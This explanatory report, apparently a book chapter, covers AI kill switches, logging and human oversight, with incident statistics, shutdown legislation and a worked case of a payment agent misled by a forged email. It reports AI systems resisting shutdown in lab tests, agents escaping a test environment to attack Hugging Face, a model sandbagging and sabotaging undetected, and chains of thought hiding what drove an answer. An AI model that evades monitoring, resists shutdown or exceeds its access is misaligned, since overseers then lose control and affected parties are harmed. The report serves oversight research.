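| One session, such as a conversation, a task or a car journey | Other sessions, and anything this one has already set in motion | The user or an overseer |
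| One operator's service | The same model at other operators | The operator |
| Every copy that the developer hosts | Copies on other people's machines | The developer |

A bank that shuts down its chatbot for giving bad advice stops only its own service. Other banks that use the same model may keep giving similar advice until the developer withdraws the model. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after a US government order, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it from everyone, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them.

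Stopping a single session is less disruptive than shutting down the whole service, but the overseer has to know which session to stop. If the error comes from the model's weights, every session shares it, and ending sessions one by one achieves little. An operator that can only shut down the whole service must cut off all its customers to stop one faulty task.

### A payment that is already on its way

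Suppose a company uses a software agent to pay its suppliers. At 2 pm the agent reads an email with new bank details, forged to look as if it came from a regular supplier. The agent instructs the bank to send £18,000 to the new account at once and another £18,000 on the first of next month. It then marks the invoice as paid, emails the supplier and notifies a second agent, which runs the warehouse, to expect a delivery. At 2.03 an overseer notices the changed account number and ends the session.

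| What the agent set in motion | Where it stands after the stop | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | Probably complete, if the bank uses an instant payment system | Ask the bank to recover the money, which may have moved on |
| Second payment | Waiting in the bank's schedule | Cancel it before the due date |
| Entry in the accounts | Wrong | Correct it, so that the real supplier gets paid |
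| Email to the supplier | Delivered, perhaps to the fraudster | Telephone the supplier on a known number |
| Message to the warehouse agent | Perhaps already acted on | Halt or correct that agent separately |

The overseer knows the agent has stopped, but may not know about the second payment or the warehouse. The bank has received both instructions and has no reason to doubt them. The real supplier may not notice anything until its money fails to arrive. The session may contain the fullest record of what the agent did, so deleting it may also delete the list of things to undo. It would be safer to withdraw the agent's access to the bank first, then pause the session and keep its contents.

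A stop can also take effect after the agent sends an instruction but before the bank confirms it. The company's records then show that the agent sent the instruction, but not whether the bank accepted it. If somebody restarts the agent and it tries again, the company may pay twice. Engineers prevent this by attaching a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each instruction. If the bank's system receives the same reference twice, it makes only one payment. The company has to store the reference outside the session so that the agent can reuse it after a restart.

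Undoing a completed action usually takes a second action, such as a refund, and often the other party's cooperation. For actions that are hard to reverse, an operator can build in a delay. If the company had held every payment to a changed account for an hour, the overseer could have cancelled both payments at 2.03. The delay would also make genuine suppliers who change banks wait an hour longer for their money.

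### When halting does harm

A system is in a safe state if people can leave it halted without causing new harm. For the payment agent, this means that no task is half finished and no instruction is waiting unnoticed. For a self-driving car, it usually means standing still out of the way of traffic, so a car that stops in the middle of a junction is not in a safe state.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked other traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for help at once that some had to wait for an answer.

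Stopping to ask is sensible for one car, but it can fail when many cars do it at once. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If 2,000 requests arrive within an hour, 800 are still waiting when it ends, and the last car in the queue will stand in the road for another 40 minutes.

Trying to reach a safe state can also injure someone. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its planned response of pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was. To choose correctly, the software would have needed to recognise what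 it had hit.

In a hospital, the harm from a halt may be harder to see. Suppose a model moves scans with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologists' list. If the hospital turns it off because it has started to miss some bleeds, the list may go back to order of arrival, and patients whose bleeds the model would still have caught would wait behind routine cases. Before halting the model, the hospital needs another way to find urgent scans, or enough radiologists to shorten the wait.

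### What makes a stop usable

Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and got caught in the steps. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders pass him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The danger was visible, the button was within reach and anyone was allowed to press it, conditions that AI systems rarely offer.

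People first have to notice the problem in time. The loss before a halt is roughly

r × a × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is the number of wrong actions per minute, a is the average loss from each, and the three times are the minutes needed to detect the problem, decide to stop and put the stop into effect. An agent that makes six wrong refunds of £50 a minute costs £300 a minute. If detection takes two minutes, the decision 30 and the halt itself one, the shop loses £9,900. A daily limit of £500, like the one described above for a shop's agent, would have ended the losses after ten refunds.

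The 30-minute figure comes from a post on Goryachev's personal blog. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its researchers and security engineers have half an hour to check whether an alert is genuine. The company also said it was working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs badly from what the system's developers intended. Automatic shutdown would remove most of the delay, but every false alarm would then halt the system.

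The overseer also needs a control that works even when the system fails. If an agent can change its own permissions, it may be able to restore access that an overseer has withdrawn, so it should not be able to alter the control. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency stop mechanisms, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

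A stop control is of little use to an employee who needs a manager's approval to use it, or who expects to be blamed for a false alarm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, has advised organisations to decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that teams should work out who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it.

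The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The agency wants organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so they can rapidly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The agency also recommends logs that show which system or user took each action. An overseer needs this information to halt one agent instead of all of them.

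DIGIT reports that the advice also covers the agent's instructions, which should state when the agent must stop and ask a person for approval. On a long task, the software may shorten its record of earlier steps to make room for new ones and lose an important restriction, so operators may have to repeat it. But the NCSC tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone, which fits the evidence above that models do not always follow them.

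A stop must also reach the other services the system is connected to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, Perez writes, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own computers but could not shut down the agents. OpenAI could shut them down, but first had to learn that they were responsible. An ordinary operator faces a smaller version of this problem when its agent has started other agents, scheduled tasks for later or obtained passwords that still work after the session ends.

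Finally, somebody or something has to take over the work when a system is stopped. A lender that still employs loan officers can turn off its credit model and send them the applications. If it has let them all go, turning off the model means making no loans, so managers may leave a faulty model running. An older version of the model can also take over, but only if the lender has kept it and knows it still works with the rest of the system.

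### What trading firms learned from Knight Capital

Stock markets had to deal with runaway software long before today's AI agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, began sending orders with new software. A technician had installed it on seven of the company's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, unused for years, and the new software used the same setting that had once activated that function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to buy and sell shares without registering that it had already filled the customers' requests.

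In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. An October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows that the company had several chances to limit the damage. Before trading began, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set them up as alarms or acted on them. During the crisis, engineers made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

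Knight's software was ordinary code that its engineers could read and change, but they still chose the wrong correction under pressure. Cutting the connection to the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but Knight had no clear procedure for when staff should do so.

A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have automatic checks that reject orders above preset financial limits, and to keep those checks under their direct and exclusive control. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating this rule. European rules in force since January 2018 go further and explicitly require a "kill functionality", which must let a firm that trades by algorithm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue to which it is connected. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff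 must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

Trading venues need a kill function of their own, which a firm can ask them to use if it cannot cancel its orders itself, for example because its computers have failed. But the rules cover only unexecuted orders, so a firm that stops after 45 minutes still owns the shares it has bought, just as the company in the payment example still has to recover its first £18,000.

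Regulators could write such precise rules partly because trading firms send orders in standard formats to a limited number of venues, all of which can cancel them. A software agent may use an email account, a bank, a calendar and a supplier's website, each with its own way of cancelling an action, or none.

### How often somebody stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He coded 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He excluded 187 because AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on.

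Of the 972 incidents that nobody stopped, 632 lacked a usable stop, which is 65 per cent, not 80. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. A stop was possible in principle in the 632 cases, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. A lack of authority therefore accounts for just over half of all 972 incidents.

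For years, American courts making bail and sentencing decisions used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it. In other cases, the obstacle is technical. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, drove under a white lorry that it had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, and stopping would have required better detection than the car had.

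The 241 stops that did occur came from these sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order by a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

Built-in switches were the least common source of stops, but the results differ for the systems most likely to need one. Among incidents with physical harm in which a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technical in 51 cases and legal in 13. For systems that act on their own over several steps, such as robotaxis and software agents, the numbers were 30 and 5. A new legal power to order a halt would have helped little in most of these cases, because nobody could have carried out the order in time.

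Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify each incident separately. In about 80 per cent of the incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent did they agree on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, but decided those about physical harm and autonomous systems himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

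The division between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on how one classes deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. Perez classes this content as a legal problem because, in his view, the law mainly lacked a duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance, and that someone who gave this more weight would class many of these cases as technical.

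The definition of a stop also leaves room for judgment. It excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so a shopping centre that took its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a child is listed under "no stop". Yet Perez counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian.

The 80 per cent figure also does not show how often stop mechanisms fail in general, because cases where an overseer halts a system before it does any damage will seldom reach the news or the database. The study is better evidence of who stops a system after something has gone publicly wrong. Its main finding, that organisations do so far more often than built-in switches, is supported by a wide margin.

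Perez found only two cases in which a system seemed to resist being stopped, and neither is clear. One was a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022; the company said the car had moved to a safer place to stop. The other was the Grok incident of May 2025, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions.

### Laws and proposals on shutdown

Seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined contain a binding requirement on stopping. Only three of these concern a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the law makes no single body responsible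 for using this power. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Government agencies can also order a suspension.

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of both houses of Congress have proposed one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would initially cover AI systems that were developed using computing power worth more than $100 million, that a company offers to others as a hosted service or through a similar connection, and that earn the company at least $500 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security could later change these definitions.

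Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the work to a backup or an earlier version.

After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of the four main steps, in proportion to the danger. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The company would carry out the order itself, keep the weights and operating records, and notify operators and users as far as practical. Disobeying could cost the company up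 to $20 million a day.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could stand for a week before the company received its first decision, though the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Hospitals and businesses that use the model would have no right of appeal under the bill.

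The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which makes sense when a laboratory tries to provoke dangerous behaviour in a controlled setting. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, and the bill does not make clear whether the exclusion would cover such an escape. The bill's thresholds also leave out developers that only publish their models' weights, though a shutdown order could not recall those models anyway.

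Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says they did so because companies are deploying increasingly advanced and autonomous systems that could cause catastrophic harm. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. He would let the companies decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that he asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. His objection stopped the bill from advancing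 that way but did not defeat it. A day earlier, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that none of three AI bills before Congress had a timetable for a vote.

Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action, and warned that a model able to improve itself might escape human control. Paul's objection applies less to the House bill, because its thresholds exclude most medical software. However, a hospital tool built on a covered model would still stop working if the government shut that model down.

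The risks of a government switch are a stronger argument against it than its cost to small developers. If many hospitals, banks and public offices depend on the same few models, shutting one down could do more damage than the fault that prompted the order. The switch would also attract attackers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) likens the scenarios behind the House bill to science fiction. The bill would require officials to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, but it does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

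Supporters of a shutdown law can answer that the government already halts models without one. The June order against Anthropic relied on export controls, and a shutdown law would at least define the grounds for an order and give the company a way to challenge it. Leaving the decision to the company, as Kennedy proposes, avoids misuse by the government. But it requires a business to switch off its own product, possibly at great cost, while the evidence is still uncertain.

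In an executive order signed on 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones. He gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to propose changes to state law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order does not require companies to install a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. He now says that "kill switch" means different things to different people and that the experts should define it, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

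*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), from the Governor of California, lists advisers including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and technical systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. The order also asks for an independent organisation to keep verifying that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Regular tests could reveal a forgotten connection or an outdated password before an emergency. Operators who took part would also find out whether their staff and backup systems could cope without the model.

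The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, so the NCSC's advice to keep an emergency shutdown is voluntary. A submission on the UK Parliament's website criticises one bill for its "inadequate framework for safe shutdown of compromised AI systems", partly because the bill does not require the technical capability to disable such systems.

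## What can logs show when the decision itself cannot be read?

After halting a system, the operator has to find out what the system did. A good log shows the model's inputs and outputs, what happened next and who approved it, but not why the weights turned those inputs into those outputs. The operator has to look for the reason by experiment, and may not find it.

### One disputed refund

Suppose a customer returns a £180 coat after 20 days. The shop's software agent refuses the refund, an employee approves the refusal, and the customer complains because the shop's website promises refunds within 30 days.

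*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently between runs, recommends recording an agent's whole path instead of only its final answer. The table follows the tutorial's list and adds the employee's part.

| What to record | Entry in this case |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's messages and order number |
| Model version | The exact version, since a product name can cover several |
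| Instructions and settings | The system prompt in force that day and the settings for random word choice |
| Retrieved documents | An old returns policy that allows only 14 days |
| Tool calls and results | An order lookup, which gave the delivery date |
| Filters, rules and retries | No rule applied; no retries |
| Output | A refusal: "outside the returns period" |
| Action taken | Request closed, email sent |
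| What the overseer saw and did | Saw the refusal and the delivery date, but not the policy; approved after four seconds |

The shop can use this record to tell the customer what happened, under which version, and who approved it. The shop also learns that the employee had no chance to notice the outdated policy.

The log shows only that the model received the old policy, which looks like the cause of the refusal. The model might have refused anyway, perhaps because of something in the customer's wording. The shop can't add up points, as the lender could with its scorecard, so it has to run the case repeatedly with the old policy and then with the current one in its place. If the model refuses 92 times in 100 with the old policy and 11 times in 100 with the current one, the old policy caused most of the refusals, and the shop should delete it. The test doesn't explain the 11 refusals under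 the current policy, which break the shop's own rule.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

The shop needs a hundred runs because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely token. In a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal, the most likely token has a 64 per cent chance at a temperature of 1, 87 per cent at 0.5 and 45 per cent at 2. A few different tokens can decide whether a support agent looks up an order or passes the dispute to a person. Two runs that differ at this point then receive different information, so their later steps may differ even more.

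The random draws come from a generator that produces the same numbers in the same order whenever it starts from the same seed. An operator that has logged the seed can therefore repeat the draws if everything else stays the same.

Rounding can make the software's answers differ between identical runs even at a temperature of zero, when it always takes the most likely token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a common 16-bit number format. The next number above 1 that this format can hold is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down to 1.

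Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which they add numbers. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, according to which outputs differ mainly because the load on the servers varies. A shop may therefore get a different answer to the same request depending on how many requests other customers sent at the time.

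Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models with random sampling turned off on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. Across the combinations, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a short set of competition mathematics problems and 1 point on a larger set. Using 32-bit calculation nearly eliminated the variation on both sets.

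These models wrote very long answers, so an early difference could affect much of the text that followed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) compared thousands of answers to fixed-seed requests sent to OpenAI's commercial API. The answers differed at only a few token positions, though one changed token can be enough to change an agent's action.

An AI system can be made to repeat its outputs exactly, but it then runs more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. In the lab's speed test, the repeatable software took 42 seconds for work that otherwise took 26. An operator would have to use the slower software from the start, not just once a decision is disputed, because it may not reproduce an answer that the faster software gave. Another project, LLM-42, guarantees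 repeatable outputs only for selected requests, so an operator could accept the slower speed just for decisions that people are likely to challenge.

None of this helps if the model has changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may switch to a new version without announcing it or changing the model's name. The shop's order database will have changed too, so a fair replay has to give the agent the recorded results instead of looking them up again. A credit model that only produces a score is easier to replay, since it usually makes no random draws. If the developer has kept the old version, rounding differences could change the decision only for applicants almost exactly at the threshold.

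### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the log includes this text, it is the closest thing the operator has to a reason. The text also influences the answer, because each token the model generates depends on the ones before it. In the refund case, a chain of thought that cited the 14-day limit would strengthen the suspicion about the old policy.

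But a model can leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by including hints to the answer in multiple-choice questions. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

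An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence, because it is a new output about an earlier one. In the work cited above, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

A model might also be able to shape its chain of thought to hide something. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes a study that OpenAI published in March 2026. The study gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple demands on their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and the models mostly failed to meet them. This was reassuring, since a model that can't avoid certain words in its reasoning is unlikely to be able to hide a plan there.

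Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at controlling its own chain of thought. It scored 60.9 per cent on this, compared with 16.1 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade site Forkast. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour. The same documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

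OpenAI found that the model Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

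An operator has good reason to investigate if a chain of thought reveals a forbidden step, but finding no forbidden step is weaker evidence of good behaviour with Astra than it was with earlier models.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing it out. Experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable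 but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

### How many cases it takes to notice drift

Logs are also useful in bulk. A model's error rate can rise while its weights stay the same, because its customers, products or scanners change. To detect this drift, the operator can check a random sample of logged cases and compare the error rate with the one it knows from earlier. The number of cases it needs is roughly

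n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the known error rate and p₁ is the higher rate the operator wants to detect. The value z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real rise, and is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. For a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, the numerator is (0.195 + 0.118)², or about 0.098, and the denominator is 0.0001, which gives about 980 cases.

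At the old rate, such a sample would contain about 10 errors, and at the new rate about 20. The operator would investigate if it found 16 or more. It would need about 90 cases to detect a jump to 5 per cent, but more than 3,500 to detect a rise to 1.5 per cent. If the operator doesn't know the old rate and has to estimate it from an earlier sample, it needs about 2,300 cases from each period to detect a doubling.

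If employees check 20 cases a day, they need 49 days to check 980. In that time, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day will make about 490 additional errors.

Someone must also know which decisions were right. The shop can check a refund against its policy, but a lender faces the same long wait for answers as it does before retraining. The checkers also have to be more accurate than the system. If they wrongly mark 1 per cent of correct decisions as errors, a true error rate of 1 per cent will look like about 2 per cent.

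An operator can spot some warning signs in the logs without knowing which decisions were correct, such as a sudden change in the share of refusals or in the ages of applicants. These signs can appear within days. But more refusals may only mean that more applicants have poor records, so the operator can use these signs to decide what to check, but not to measure the error rate.

### The records of the Hugging Face attack

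Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, described above, from logs that the agents left on a service they had used. Its account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The account is precise about what happened and when, but more cautious about the motive. Hugging Face says only that it was "able to infer" that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test.

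OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, and on 20 July found evidence that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The link became clear when the companies compared evidence. Login details in files OpenAI had preserved matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

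An earlier sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a test of the same kind but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

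OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the records, and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company already knew what had happened, so this check provides little evidence about false alarms. It does suggest that such a reviewer could have raised an alarm from the records at the time. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, could not determine from their analysis how OpenAI had handled the June alert. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

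### What EU law requires people to record

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Many systems used in credit, employment and medicine are classed as high-risk. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, follow the system after its sale and monitor it in use. The requirement applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

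The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for a credit or medical model. A provider could log each score and its time but leave out the retrieved documents or the exact prompt, and the operator might discover the gap only during a dispute.

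Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the retention period as one appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be long enough for a refund decision, but a lender that wants to study why loans failed after two years needs to keep its records longer.

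Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight. A guide from Spain's AI regulator, dated 10 December 2025, described the draft as still under development and offered non-binding advice (AESIA, 2025). The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a separate standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. Without a finished standard, an operator has to specify in its contract what the log should contain.

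### Privacy, storage and unread records

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute may hold bank details, medical histories and private messages. Employees could misuse it, and thieves would find it valuable. An operator can limit access, delete old entries and mask account numbers, but masking may remove the detail that affected the output. The agent should not be able to change or delete its log, since a mistaken or misbehaving agent could destroy the evidence.

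Logs are cheap to store for credit scores and expensive for video from cars. For agents, the cost depends on how the operator saves the data. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps on a task, and at each step the model receives the entire history, which grows steadily to 400 kilobytes. Saving every input in full takes about 10 megabytes per task, compared with 0.4 for saving only what is new. At 100,000 tasks a day, six months of logs would fill about 180 terabytes with full inputs, or 7 with only the new data.

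Reading logged decisions costs far more than storing them. At two minutes each, reading 10,000 decisions a day would occupy about 42 full-time employees. Most operators therefore use software to pick out suspicious cases. Someone must also be expected to act on the warnings, as shown by the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored. The software will miss kinds of errors that nobody has specified, so the operator should also have people read a random sample.

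## Can the people who watch the system catch and reverse its errors?

People can catch errors that show up in the output or in records they can check, if they have the time and authority to act. They are much worse at spotting a wrong judgment that looks like a right one, and they sometimes reverse correct decisions. When a system makes few errors, these mistaken reversals can cancel nearly all the benefit of review.

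### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this only by meeting four conditions:

- Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that nobody considers.
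- Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or hours of dull watching can prevent.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected.

An unreadable system mainly limits what its overseer can know, but the overseer does not always need to know why the system acted as it did. A worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague can press the stop button without knowing why the arm moved. A loan officer reviewing a network's refusal has no such visible warning, and has to assess the application themselves to find out whether the refusal was right.

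In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly.

Unreadable weights also limit causal power, since the loan officer can reverse one refusal but cannot stop the network from refusing the next similar applicant. The other two conditions depend more on the job and the employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected cases in which one or more of the conditions failed. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that often prove wrong, including these four:

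| Wrong assumption | Condition that failed | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can override the system | Causal power | Polish job-centre advisers could formally change how a program classified job seekers, but some managers discouraged or banned it |
| Overseers know what to do | Epistemic access | Police and judges in the Basque Country often lacked training in how to use scores for the risk of partner violence |
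| Overseers are able to do the task | Self-control | The safety driver of an Uber test car was reportedly watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff had targets for the number of debt notices, and many issued automated notices without proper review |

The list also includes warnings against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, or that people and machines necessarily work better together. An organisation should not rely on overseers to make up for a defective system.

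### Forms of human review

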